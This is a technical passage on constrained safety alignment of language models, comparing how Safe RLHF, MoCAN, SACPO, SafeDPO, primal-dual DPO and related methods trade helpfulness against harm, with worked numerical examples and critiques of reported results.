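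To bring harmful answers down to 5 per cent, the developer would have to set the limit at about −0.54 instead of zero. A third of all replies would then be refusals. Raising λ further mostly turns careful answers into refusals, because the cost model gives refusals a lower cost than careful answers even though both are safe. The rectified cost of Peng and colleagues avoids this by setting the cost of every safe reply to zero. With it, only 19 per cent of replies would be refusals at the same 5 per cent rate of harmful answers.

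The result also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose half of all prompts are ordinary questions, and every reply to them has a cost of −2. At λ = 0 the average cost is −0.28, which already meets the limit, so λ stays at zero even though the model gives the harmful answer to 78 per cent of the risky questions. A developer who reports a limit on average cost therefore also needs to report which prompts went into the average.

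### Adjusting λ during training

*Safe RLHF* applied this approach to a language model by adjusting λ as training went on. The researchers ran three rounds, each of which worked as follows:

1. The current model wrote three to six different replies to each prompt, and raters labelled and compared them.
2. The researchers trained a reward model and a cost model on those judgements.
3. The language model wrote two new replies to each training prompt, and the reward and cost models scored them.
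4. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each change to the policy, made replies with a high r − λc more likely.
5. The program updated λ from a moving average of the cost, then returned to step 3 with the next prompts.

The rule for λ was:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − threshold)

The step size α was 0.01 in the first round and 0.04 afterwards. If λ is 1, α is 0.04 and the average cost is 1 above the threshold, one update raises λ by about 4 per cent. The logarithm keeps λ positive but makes a small λ slow to recover. At λ = 0.1, the same excess cost raises λ by only 0.4 per cent, and returning to 1 takes about 225 updates. After a long stretch of safe replies, the penalty could therefore return slowly if the model began to do harm again.

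The algorithm also divides r − λc by 1 + λ, so that a large λ does not make the updates too large. It does not divide the KL penalty, so the reference model has more influence when λ is high. Relative to the other terms, the penalty counts twice as much at λ = 3 as at λ = 1. The trained model therefore only approximates the solution above, in which β stays fixed.

The threshold was 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. The example with three replies suggests a good reason to lower it, since an average of zero can still allow many harmful replies. But a threshold of −3 doesn't translate directly into a rate of harm, so the researchers could learn what it achieved only by having people label the finished model's replies.

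*Safe RLHF* reports gains in Elo ratings, which turn the results of pairwise comparisons into points. Based on human judgements, the final model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness over the starting model, which means that judges should prefer it about 89 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 80 per cent for harmlessness. Based on GPT-4's judgements, the gains were 245 and 268 points. These gains come from three rounds of new prompts and labels as well as from the constraint, so they don't measure what λ contributed.

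A comparison with fixed weights comes closer to isolating the effect of adapting λ. The researchers trained models with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low weights improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and very high weights did the reverse. Even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adaptive method, as judged by GPT-4. This is surprising because, in theory, the right fixed weight should do just as well. The best weight may lie between those tested, or adapting λ may help because training is too short to reach the exact solution.

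### Why the method is only partly offline

*Safe RLHF* uses a fixed set of human labels within each round, but raters label a new batch of replies at the start of every round, and the model generates new replies throughout training. Latham and Moharrami classify the method as online when comparing it with their own, which learns from a fixed set of pairs.

Because the model writes new replies, the program can measure their average cost instead of estimating it from an old log. However, it relies on a cost model that may underestimate the harm of unfamiliar text. Fresh labels in the next round can correct this error, but a strictly offline method gets no new labels. Du and colleagues' primal-dual DPO also adjusts λ repeatedly, but it trains the language model on preference pairs.

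### Why λ can keep oscillating

The language model and λ each respond to the other. When cost is high, λ rises and the model becomes more cautious. λ then falls, and the model becomes less cautious again. The two usually settle if the steps are small, but may not if they are large.

Suppose that in the example with three replies, the model reaches the best policy for the current λ before each update to λ, which then changes by the average cost times a step size. With a step size of 0.5, λ settles near 0.93 after a few updates. With a step size of 2, λ keeps jumping between roughly 0.55 and 1.7, and the share of harmful answers swings between more than 40 per cent and less than 5 per cent. Real training adds further delays because the model needs many updates of its own to respond to a new λ.

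Huang and colleagues note that alternating updates may not converge even though the problem is convex, meaning that any local optimum is also a global one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* adds that guarantees for Lagrangian methods often apply only to the average over training, and that averaging the many versions of a large model is impractical. A developer releases one version, which may come from a point in training when λ was too low.

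*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the multiplier λ within fixed bounds and updating it several times per policy update. Liu, Wu and colleagues prove that such an algorithm approaches a point where small changes bring no further improvement. The proof assumes that the objective curves downwards as λ changes. An ordinary Lagrangian is linear in λ, so the designer must add something like a small penalty on λ² to meet this condition.

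### Finding λ before training

The exact solution offers a way to avoid the oscillation altogether. For each λ, the best achievable value of L is:

D(λ) = β E[ln Z_λ(x)]

This is the dual function D, and the λ that minimises it is the right one for the constrained problem. The slope of D at λ is minus the average cost of π_λ, so if the minimum is above λ = 0, the average cost there is zero. In the example, D is 1.55 at λ = 0, 0.87 at λ = 0.93 and 1.08 at λ = 1.6.

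D depends only on the reference model's replies and their scores. A developer can therefore estimate it before training, by sampling replies from the reference model and averaging exp((r − λc)/β) over them. Huang and colleagues call this approach one-shot because the language model needs only one training run after λ is known. Their first algorithm, MoCAN, works as follows:

1. The reference model writes many replies to each prompt, and a reward model and a cost model score them.
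2. A program uses these scores to find the λ that minimises D.
3. For each pair of replies in a dataset, the program calculates r − λc and picks a winner at random, with odds set by the Bradley-Terry formula.
4. The language model trains on these artificial preferences with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

This is closer to offline training than *Safe RLHF* is, because the model being trained writes no replies until training is finished. The preferences in step 4 can also come from existing pairs of replies.

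Huang and colleagues require the average safety score to exceed the reference model's by a chosen margin, rather than to meet an absolute threshold. In the example with three replies, the reference model has an average cost of 0.65, so a margin of 0.65 is the same as a limit of zero.

The test of MoCAN used 128 replies from Alpaca-7B to each of 1,000 prompts to calculate λ for eight margins between −1.4 and 5.4. The trained models' gains in safety closely matched the predictions. The same cost model was used to calculate λ and to measure the gains, so this result supports the calculation of λ but not the accuracy of the cost model.

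In a more independent check, with GPT-4 Turbo as the evaluator, MoCAN was the safest method tested at any given level of helpfulness. The comparison included plain DPO and the model from the first round of *Safe RLHF*. This result supports the theoretical claim that a well-chosen fixed λ can be enough, although the comparison left out the stronger model from the third round.

The number of replies per prompt mattered more than the number of prompts. For reasonably large margins, λ stabilized after about 600 prompts. With fewer than about 100 replies per prompt, λ was too high, especially for strict margins. This is likely because a small sample often misses the safe replies. In the example, half of the reference model's replies are harmful, so a sample of three contains only harmful ones an eighth of the time. No λ can lower the estimated cost for such a sample, so λ has to rise to lower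 the cost further in other samples. An overly high λ makes the chatbot safer than required but less helpful.

A small β makes sampling harder. At β = 0.1, which Huang and colleagues used, one extra point of r − λc makes a reply about 22,000 times as likely relative to the others. A reply with a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 could become the most common, but a sample of 128 replies would include it only about 1.3 per cent of the time. The predictions may have held up because DPO is also unlikely to find such rare replies.

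PeCAN, the second algorithm, needs no separate reward or cost model. It uses DPO to train one language model on helpfulness labels and another on safety labels. A reply's safety score is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the safety model and its probability under the reference model. The reply counts as safe if the safety model gives it the higher probability. The reward for helpfulness is calculated in the same way from the helpfulness model. A program then finds λ from these scores, and a third training run produces the chatbot.

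These scores leave out a constant that differs from prompt to prompt, so PeCAN has to use a margin instead of an absolute threshold. PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN, mainly because the two preliminary models captured human preferences imperfectly. Huang and colleagues did not test whether PeCAN met its safety margin.

### A fixed penalty for exceeding the limit

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also keeps λ fixed, but applies it only when the average cost exceeds the limit d:

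maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − λ · max(E[c(x, y)] − d, 0)

Training also adds a KL penalty. Once the policy is within the limit, lowering its cost further brings no benefit, so even a very large λ does not push the model towards refusing everything. In the example with three replies, any λ above 0.93 gives the same policy, with an average cost of zero. With an ordinary penalty and λ = 4, the model would refuse 64 per cent of the time.

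The method comes with a theorem. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, then the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε. It also earns at least as much reward as the best policy that respects the limit. The argument is short. The best policy within the limit pays no penalty, so a policy that exceeds the limit can win only if its extra reward covers the penalty. The extra reward is at most R_max, so the excess cost can be at most R_max/λ. With rewards up to 2 and a tolerance of 0.1, λ must be at least 20. (The theorem as published also allows rewards down to −R_max. The extra reward could then be twice as large, and λ would have to double.)

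This result is weaker than the word "certifiable" suggests, because the theorem applies to the best possible policy, which training may not find. The paper also states that its method enforces safety on average, not for each reply. In the example, the policy with an average cost of zero still gives harmful answers about a quarter of the time. The paper's own cost model reduces this problem by scoring every reply between 0 and 1, so safe replies can't offset harmful ones with negative costs. If every harmful reply scored at least 0.9, an average cost limit of 0.1 would allow at most about 11 per cent of replies to be harmful.

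A fixed penalty removes the oscillation of λ, but it can make the policy less stable. The penalty switches on when the measured average crosses the limit and off when it crosses back. With a large λ, each crossing abruptly changes the direction of training. The researchers chose a moderate value by experiment rather than using the theorem's value, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to the model they tested.

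Human judges compared the new model with others on 1,172 prompts. Against the *Safe RLHF* model, it won 677 comparisons on harmlessness and lost 455, and won 602 on helpfulness and lost 503. Against SACPO, which trains on preference pairs in stages, it clearly led on helpfulness, with 695 wins to 461. Its lead on harmlessness, 554 to 509, is small enough to be due to chance.

On 120 prompts designed to get around safety training, the new model gave 106 safe replies and the *Safe RLHF* model gave 22. These counts come from the same cost model used to train the new model, so the gap is probably exaggerated. The new model also differs from the *Safe RLHF* model in both its cost model and its penalty, so the comparisons cannot show how much the fixed penalty helped.

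### Applying λ while a frozen model replies

Chittepu and colleagues' method, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation, doesn't train the language model. They calculate λ much as MoCAN does, from the reference model's scored replies. Because the average cost can only fall as λ rises, they can find λ by binary search, which halves the range of possible values at each step. For each user message, the language model writes N replies, and a program sends the one with the highest r − λc. This selection step is known as best-of-N sampling.

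The selection step resembles CHAI's choice from a short list of replies, but adds an explicit penalty for harm. A developer can tighten the limit by recalculating λ, without retraining the model. However, the system must generate N replies to every message and compute two scores for each. The penalty can also let a harmful reply through if its reward is high enough. At λ = 0.93, the careful answer in the example scores about 1.5, but a harmful answer with a reward of 4 and a cost of 2 would score 2.1 and be chosen. A filter with a cost cutoff below 2 would block it.

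Best-of-N sampling does not follow the exact formula, because it always sends the highest-scoring reply instead of choosing at random. In the example with N = 5, it sends a harmful answer about 97 per cent of the time when λ is just below 0.4, and about 17 per cent of the time when λ is just above. The share drops again, to about 3 per cent, once λ passes about 0.67 and a refusal also outscores the harmful answer. At λ = 0.93, the average cost is zero under the formula but −0.49 under best-of-N sampling. Over many varied prompts the jumps should average out into a smooth curve, but a developer should still measure the cost of the replies sent.

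Chittepu and colleagues measured the average cost for two models with 3 billion parameters each. It was above the limit when λ was smaller than the calculated value, which was 0.6 for Llama-3.2-3B. Larger values brought the cost below the limit but reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. They trained the cost model on comparisons, which cannot establish the point where harm begins. The result therefore shows that the method can reach a chosen average cost, but not that this average is safe.

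They then compared methods on 1,024 prompts, scoring the replies with a separate pair of reward and cost models. At λ = 0 the selected replies were very harmful. At λ = 0.6 the method had the best balance of helpfulness against harm among those that leave the model unchanged, and it was more helpful than SafeDPO, which trains the model directly on safety preferences. The model trained with *Safe RLHF* had the best balance overall.

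GPT-4o-mini, used as a second judge, gave nearly the same ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness at λ = 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge treating the two qualities as one, since its ratings for them had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. That may partly explain the result, but the same judge rated replies as less harmful as λ rose when the researchers used other selection methods, so it could detect some differences in harm. The cost model may instead have given different scores to best-of-N replies that differ little in actual harm. Human raters could help settle this.

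The other methods apply r − λc to each word as the model writes. They are less closely tied to the average limit, because nobody can calculate exactly how each word affects all the replies that might follow. All three produced less helpful replies than the unmodified model, according to the reward model. The strongest, CD-Q, trains a network to predict the future score of an unfinished reply, much as a critic does.

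λ depends on the prompts used to calculate it. If real users ask more dangerous questions than those prompts contain, λ will be too low. Chittepu and colleagues suggest recalculating λ on many random resamples of the prompts and using one of the higher values. This allows for chance variation in the sample, but not for kinds of dangerous requests that the sample never included.

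## Training directly on fixed pairs of replies

*Safe RLHF* and MoCAN both need a reward model and a cost model before they can train the chatbot. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips those models and trains the chatbot directly on the recorded pairs of replies. This suits offline data, but DPO was designed for one kind of preference, and training a helpful chatbot under a limit on harm involves two.

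### From the best policy to a loss

For a reward r without any cost, the best policy is the reference model's probability times exp(r/β), divided by Z(x). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The unknown Z(x) is the same for every reply to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels. If raters preferred reply y_w to reply y_l, the negative logarithm of the probability of that choice is:

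−log σ(β log [π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)])

This is the DPO loss. Training lowers it by making y_w more likely relative to y_l than it was under the reference model. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of y_w and halving that of y_l gives a difference of only 0.14, which predicts that 53 per cent of raters would prefer y_w.

The loss suits offline data because it needs only the probabilities of replies already in the dataset. The model writes nothing during training, and no reward model has to score unfamiliar text. The drawback is that training never shows what the model would now write.

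### Why separate labels are an obstacle

To train for r − λc in the same way, a developer would need pairs that people had ranked by r − λc. Du and colleagues point out that such pairs do not exist, because raters judge helpfulness and harm separately. A developer cannot deduce the combined ranking from the two separate ones, because the raters' choices show which reply is more helpful and which is more harmful, but not by how much. In the earlier example with three replies, the harmful answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 2, and the careful answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of −0.5, so the harmful answer ranks higher only if λ is below 0.4.

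In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) dealt with this by training a reward model and a cost model. They re-ranked the pairs by r − λc, ran DPO on the new rankings, adjusted λ and repeated the process. They report higher rewards than an earlier constrained method under the same safety limit. But training two extra models and running DPO repeatedly brings back much of the computation that DPO was meant to avoid. Three later methods use neither model.

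### Training for one aim, then the other

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, train for helpfulness first and for safety afterwards. Their method, SACPO, relies on the fact that exp(a + b) = exp(a) · exp(b). If π_r is the best policy for reward alone, the best policy for r − λc is proportional to:

π_r(y | x) · exp(−λc(x, y)/β)

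In the example with three replies, π_r refuses 4 per cent of the time, gives the careful answer 17 per cent of the time and the harmful answer 78 per cent. Multiplying these by exp(−0.93c) and rescaling gives 21, 54 and 24 per cent, the same policy that training on both scores at once would produce at λ = 0.93.

The second stage can therefore use ordinary DPO with π_r as the reference model and β/λ in place of β. If raters judged y_s less harmful than y_h, the loss is:

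−log σ((β/λ) log [π(y_s | x)/π_r(y_s | x)] − (β/λ) log [π(y_h | x)/π_r(y_h | x)])

A larger λ makes β/λ smaller, which lets the model move further from π_r to improve safety. The two stages can use different prompts and even different kinds of label. Wachi and colleagues also tried KTO, which learns from single replies marked good or bad. In theory, the order of the stages makes no difference.

They tested SACPO on Alpaca-7B with more than 30,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and used GPT-4 to compare the results with the starting model. They measured helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and safety on 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. They used separate sets because, in early trials on dangerous prompts, safe models had received higher helpfulness ratings than the researchers thought they deserved.

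Training for helpfulness and then for safety with DPO gave better results than *Safe RLHF* on both measures. However, the safety test had only 83 prompts, so a win rate of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. KTO worked well in the helpfulness stage but much worse in the safety stage, and Wachi and colleagues could not explain why. Reversing the order of the two stages usually made little difference, but it mattered at the strictest setting, so the exact theory describes real training only roughly.

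SACPO does not find the right λ for a given limit, so Wachi and colleagues trained models at many values of β/λ and compared them. P-SACPO, a variant that needs less training, trains one model with a deliberately high λ and then averages its weights with those of the helpful model. Averaging the logarithms of the two models' probabilities, with one quarter from a model trained at λ = 10 and three quarters from the helpful model, would give exactly the best policy for λ = 2.5 after rescaling. Averaging the networks' weights only approximates this, but it let Wachi and colleagues try several balances between helpfulness and safety without further training.

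They also derived a bound on how far SACPO's policy might exceed its safety limit. The bound grows exponentially with the errors in the estimated reward and safety scores, divided by β. At β = 0.1, a combined error of 0.5 contributes a factor of about 22,000, so the bound is informative only when the estimates are very good. An incorrect λ also adds to the error, and Du and colleagues object that SACPO does nothing to keep that part small.

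### Reordering unsafe pairs

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDPO*, train only one model. They start from the strict requirement that no reply may be unsafe, rather than from a limit on the average. The data must record which reply is more helpful and whether each reply is safe. If the more helpful reply is unsafe and the other one is safe, SafeDPO swaps them, so that the safe reply becomes the preferred one. It then minimises:

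−log σ(u − (s_l − s_w)Δ)

Here u is the difference inside the DPO loss, s is 1 for an unsafe reply and 0 for a safe one, and Δ is a margin the developer chooses. The margin affects the loss only when one reply is safe and the other is not.

Take the earlier question about a neighbour's barking dog, with the sedative as reply A and a talk with the neighbour as reply B. Suppose raters found A more helpful, because it would work that same night, but labelled it unsafe. SafeDPO would process the pair as follows:

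1. The record lists A as the preferred reply, with s = 1, and B as the other, with s = 0. Plain DPO would make A more likely.
2. A is unsafe and B is safe, so the program swaps them. B is now y_w and A is y_l.
3. Since s_l − s_w = 1, the loss for the pair is −log σ(u − Δ).

Before training, u is zero. Without a margin, the loss is 0.69 and the pair has half of its maximum influence on the model. With Δ = 5, the loss is 5.01 and the influence is over 99 per cent of the maximum. The influence falls to half only when u reaches 5, which at β = 0.1 requires increasing the probability of B relative to A by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. This factor is less extreme than it looks, because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each reply has 80 tokens, the model can reach it by raising the probability of each token in B by 37 per cent and lowering that of each token in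 A by 27 per cent.

In theory, the strict requirement has an advantage over a large λ. In the example with three replies, the best policy that never gives the harmful answer refuses 20 per cent of the time and gives the careful answer the other 80 per cent. Setting λ = 4 also eliminates the harmful answer, but 64 per cent of replies are then refusals. SafeDPO labels refusals and careful answers as equally safe, so it ranks them by helpfulness.

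The trained models did not fully keep this advantage. In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues report near-perfect safety "at the cost of conservativeness", possibly because the safe reply in a swapped pair is often a refusal, so swapping also teaches the model to refuse. According to a published summary of *SafeDPO*, 96.87 per cent of replies to PKU-SafeRLHF prompts were harmless, and training was 25 times faster than with *Safe RLHF*.

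Swapping also ignores how severe the harm is, and a developer cannot use Δ to set a permitted level of harm. Pairs in which both replies are unsafe are a particular problem, because ranking them by helpfulness would favour the more useful of two harmful replies. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) remove such pairs in *BSO*, a method that builds on SafeDPO. They argue that the best safe policy gives both replies almost no probability, so their order is irrelevant. That is true of the best policy, but a pair that has been removed cannot train the model to make either reply less likely. If half of all replies are unsafe and the two in each pair are independent, this removes a quarter of the data, much of which probably concerns the most dangerous prompts.

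### Taking reward differences from a helpful model

Du and colleagues' primal-dual DPO starts with an ordinary DPO model, π_r, trained on the helpfulness pairs. They then write the cost in terms of the reward and the policy π that is best for r − λc:

c(x, y) = (1/λ) (r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] − β log Z(x))

Z(x) here belongs to r − λc, but it still cancels when two costs are compared. The remaining unknown is the difference between the rewards of the two replies, which the helpful model supplies as the difference between their values of β log [π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula for harm gives a loss for each pair in which raters judged y_h more harmful than y_s:

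−log σ((1/λ)(G(y_h) − G(y_s)))

where G(y) = β log [π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] − β log [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]

The two π_ref terms in G cancel, leaving β log [π_r(y | x)/π(y | x)]. The loss is then identical to the one SACPO uses in its safety stage. For a fixed λ, the two methods therefore have the same target, although their derivations differ. In practice they differ in details such as where the second stage starts. SACPO continues from the helpful model, while Du and colleagues restart from the original model and use the helpful one only for comparison.

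What distinguishes the full primal-dual algorithm is that it also searches for λ. Each round has three steps after the helpful model is ready:

1. The program trains a model on the harm pairs with the current λ.
2. That model writes new replies, and several people label each one safe or unsafe. The program converts the share of "unsafe" labels, p, into a cost of ln(p/(1 − p)). If eight of ten people call a reply unsafe, its cost is 1.39.
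3. The program adjusts λ to the average cost, much as *Safe RLHF* does, but keeps it between zero and a fixed maximum.

The new labels set the zero point, which comparisons alone cannot determine. Collecting them requires people to judge what each new model writes, so the full algorithm is no longer offline. Du and colleagues prove that the average cost approaches the limit under conditions that include good coverage, but their proof is for this full version.

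They did not run it with human labellers, because fresh labels are expensive. They tested two substitutes instead. One keeps λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4 and is fully offline. The other, called adaLag, starts from the model trained at λ = 2 and adjusts λ for 20 more training steps, with an existing cost model in place of the labellers. This took less than an hour on four graphics processors.

### What the primal-dual experiments found

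Du and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF and scored its replies with a reward model and a cost model from the *Safe RLHF* project, whose chatbots are called Beaver. On PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, their methods did worse than Beaver-v3, the final *Safe RLHF* chatbot. They report that the fixed-λ models were about as good as P-SACPO there and that adaLag was better. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions, both versions led all the other methods. (The scores measured helpfulness and harmlessness, so they do not show that the answers were true.)

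Beaver-v3 needed three trained models and, according to its developers, eight large graphics processors, while the fixed-λ method needed two models and one processor. Beaver-v3 also benefited from several rounds of fresh labels. Its lead on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts may also be partly due to the scoring models, which come from the same project as Beaver-v3 and were trained on similar data.

The claim that adaLag improves on a fixed λ is harder to accept. The table below shows some of the scores Du and colleagues report for several versions on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts. Harmlessness is the average cost with its sign reversed, so higher is better in both columns.

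| Version | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 3, all helpfulness pairs | 10.60 | 0.14 |
| λ = 3, 1% of helpfulness pairs | 12.12 | −0.69 |
| adaLag, cost limit 1.4 | 2.47 | −12.34 |
| adaLag, cost limit 1.495 | −3.05 | −9.96 |
| adaLag, cost limit 1.5 | −4.54 | −4.26 |
| adaLag, cost limit 1.6 | −5.63 | 1.66 |

Du and colleagues chose a limit of 1.495 for their main experiments. At that limit, adaLag scores far below the fixed-λ model on both measures, which contradicts the paper's account of its main results. One set of figures may contain an error, or the models may have come from different runs. Raising the limit from 1.495 to 1.5 also increased helpfulness by an implausibly large 5.7 points, which suggests that 20 steps of training give unstable results. The average cost of 3.05 is about twice the chosen limit, though a different cost model measured cost during training.

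The fixed-λ results are more consistent. The average cost of −10.60 is far below zero, so if the limit is zero and the cost model is right, λ = 3 is much stricter than necessary. Using only 1 per cent of the roughly 27,000 helpfulness pairs reduced helpfulness by just 0.83 points. Either a few hundred pairs are enough to learn the reward differences, or the helpful model contributes little to the final result at this setting.

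Du and colleagues found their method much better than SafeDPO, but the comparison was not quite fair to SafeDPO. They ran its published code with the original settings but, so that every method would start from the same model, skipped the preliminary stage in which Kim and colleagues fine-tune the model on the recorded replies. Kim and colleagues chose those settings for a model with that extra training, and the settings may not suit a model without it.

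### Later methods and outside comparisons

Nguyen and colleagues describe SafeDPO's margin as unexplained in the original paper and give a reason for it. If a developer subtracts a fixed penalty C from the reward of every unsafe reply, the DPO derivation produces the same margin term, with C in place of Δ. But their derivation keeps the pairs in their original order, while SafeDPO applies the margin after swapping. Suppose 73 per cent of raters find the sedative advice more helpful, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1, and C is 5. The derivation then gives a finite target in which u favours the safe reply by 4. After swapping, every record shows the safe reply winning, so the loss keeps falling however far apart training pushes the two replies. Swapping therefore has the effect of an extremely large C, and the margin adds to that effect.

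BSO keeps the swap but changes how much each pair counts. SafeDPO caps each pair's influence, while BSO can let it keep growing when the safe reply is far behind its target. Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B on about 27,000 pairs, and report a better balance of helpfulness and harmlessness than with SafeDPO, SACPO or *Safe RLHF*. On the smaller model, 30 was the best of eight values tried for C, and values of 40 or more made the model less helpful and no safer. Letting the influence of safe winners grow too quickly made both the helpfulness and harmlessness scores collapse. These models are small, and Beaver models did the scoring here too.

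Chittepu and colleagues found that *Safe RLHF* outperformed SafeDPO. Their comparison is a more independent check because they proposed neither method. Scores from GPT-4o-mini and the Beaver models gave the same ranking. The result is consistent with Beaver-v3's lead over primal-dual DPO, but it conflicts with the results of Wachi and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues, who each found that their own method beat *Safe RLHF*. Different starting models, prompts and amounts of tuning could explain the disagreement. Direct training on pairs clearly takes less computation, but it remains unsettled whether it matches constrained reinforcement learning with freshly written replies.

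### Replies that the pairs do not contain

All these losses depend only on how likely one recorded reply is relative to another. They place no direct limit on replies that are missing from the data, so training can make such replies more likely. In the example of the barking dog, suppose the model could also give a third reply, C, which suggests throwing fireworks over the fence and never appears in the data. The table shows two ways training could change the model.

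| | Reference model | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, talk to the neighbour | 0.30 | 0.787 | 0.03 |
| A, sedative in the food | 0.50 | 0.013 | 0.0005 |
| C, fireworks (not in the data) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.9695 |

The DPO loss is the same in both outcomes because B is 60 times as likely as A in each, but in the second the model recommends fireworks 97 per cent of the time. Measuring the KL divergence from the reference model would reveal the difference, since it is about 0.71 in the first outcome and 1.46 in the second. Algorithms such as PPO can estimate this divergence from the replies the model writes during training. DPO includes the KL penalty only through the derivation of its loss, and that derivation guarantees the right policy only if the data determine the probability of every reply.

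In theory, fixed pairs of replies can determine the whole policy, given enough data. Nguyen and colleagues prove that matching the correct ratio for every pair is sufficient. Their proof requires data in which every possible reply has some chance of appearing, and no real dataset comes close to that for free text. Latham and Moharrami note that, even in theory, giving every reply some probability does not guarantee good coverage, because rare replies may appear too seldom to be informative.

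Other solutions change the training. IPO, a variant of DPO, replaces the loss with a squared error. *Suan* (2026), a later paper on these methods that also discusses SafeDPO, describes this as a way to stop the gap between the two replies from growing without bound. The change removes the incentive to keep lowering the probability of a disliked reply, but it still leaves C unconstrained, because the squared error depends on the same ratio. The preliminary fine-tuning in SafeDPO should also help, by making the recorded replies likely to begin with and leaving less probability for others. A developer could also add a term that rewards a high probability for the preferred reply. In the table, that would favour the first outcome, where the probability of B rises, over the second, where it falls.

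Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute severe overfitting in safety training to models learning one reply in a pair better than the other. They adjust how strongly training acts on each reply and report better safety with little loss of general ability. Their method addresses a related problem but still relies on recorded replies.

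Du and colleagues propose collecting the missing data. An extended version of their algorithm gives the model a bonus for trying replies that the data cover poorly, and people then label the results. They prove that this version's error no longer depends on how well the original dataset covers the possible replies, but they do not test it in their experiments. The model would suggest the fireworks to a rater, which is safer than suggesting them to a user but is no longer offline training.

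Safety training can also fail on unfamiliar prompts. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, found that models with safety training, including DPO, remain vulnerable when users disguise a harmful request with indirect or deceptive wording. They conclude from experiments on the models' internal workings that the models often refuse without reasoning about why a request is harmful. Training on blunt questions, such as those in BeaverTails, does little to teach that reasoning.

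## Guarantees and checks before release

A chatbot can stay within its harm limit during training but exceed it after release, because the model that scores harm made mistakes, the data were too thin, or users ask different questions. The weakest guarantee a developer can offer is that the average harm score will stay within the limit. A developer could offer a stronger guarantee by attaching a confidence level to that average, limiting the whole distribution of scores, or promising that every reply will be safe.

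### Bounds on the average cost

Most methods that use a Lagrange multiplier aim to keep the average cost below a threshold, but this does not prove that the trained model meets it. In their paper on Lagrangian Reward Augmentation, Chittepu and colleagues describe the limit they take from *Safe RLHF* as a soft constraint, which penalizes harm.

Du and colleagues prove a firmer result for the full version of primal-dual DPO, which collects fresh safety labels. With a high probability that the developer chooses, the average cost exceeds the limit by no more than the sum of three errors:

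1. The first comes from stopping after a finite number of training rounds. It halves when the number of rounds quadruples.
2. The second comes from estimating each model's average cost from a limited number of replies and labels.
3. The third comes from coverage. It is large if the best policy, or the policies that training produces, often give replies that the recorded pairs hardly contain.

The proof assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true rewards and costs lie within known bounds. It also assumes that some policy has an average cost strictly below the limit, which is a mild requirement because a model that refuses harmful questions would probably meet it. The guarantee applies to a policy picked at random from all the training rounds, so it does not specifically cover the policy from the last round.

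The theorem shows which data would help a real chatbot but gives no usable number. It treats all combinations of prompt and reply as unrelated, and the coverage error grows with the square root of the number of combinations. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, like that of the model Du and colleagues trained, a single prompt has about 10⁹⁰ possible twenty-token replies. The coverage error for costs also includes a factor of roughly e^C + e^(−C) + 2, where C is the largest possible cost. The factor is about 5 for C = 1 and 22,000 for C = 10. It grows this fast because raters almost always agree when one reply is far more harmful than another, so their choices reveal little about the size of the gap.

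### A certificate from recorded pairs

Latham and Moharrami use recorded pairs alone, and their more cautious algorithm stops if it cannot certify a policy. Applied to a limit on average cost, it works as follows:

1. The program fits the scores to the recorded pairs and calculates ε, a bound on the error in any reply's cost that holds with high probability.
2. It tightens the limit by ε.
3. It checks whether any policy can meet the tightened limit according to the estimated costs. If none can, it stops.
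4. Otherwise it narrows down λ by repeatedly halving a range, and returns a policy that meets the tightened limit.

With a limit of 0.2 and an ε of 0.05, a policy's estimated average cost has to be 0.15 or less, so that the true average is within the limit even if the estimate is 0.05 too low. If the lowest estimate for any policy is 0.17, the algorithm returns no policy, although the true average cost of the one with that estimate may well be within the limit.

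The certificate depends on strong assumptions. Raters must follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the true scores must be a weighted sum of known features of the text. The developer must also know how often each prompt occurs and be able to calculate exact averages over all possible replies. Latham and Moharrami warn that fitting a weighted sum to a network's features does not show that the true scores have this form.

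Even when the assumptions hold, ε can be too large to be useful. Latham and Moharrami had about 74,000 pairs in their experiment and described each reply with 768 features. If the scores lie between −1 and 1 and the pairs cover all the features as evenly as possible, reducing ε to 0.1 under their general formula would take about 2.7 billion pairs, ignoring constant factors. They recommend sharper bounds based only on the features of the replies a particular policy gives, which may require far fewer pairs.

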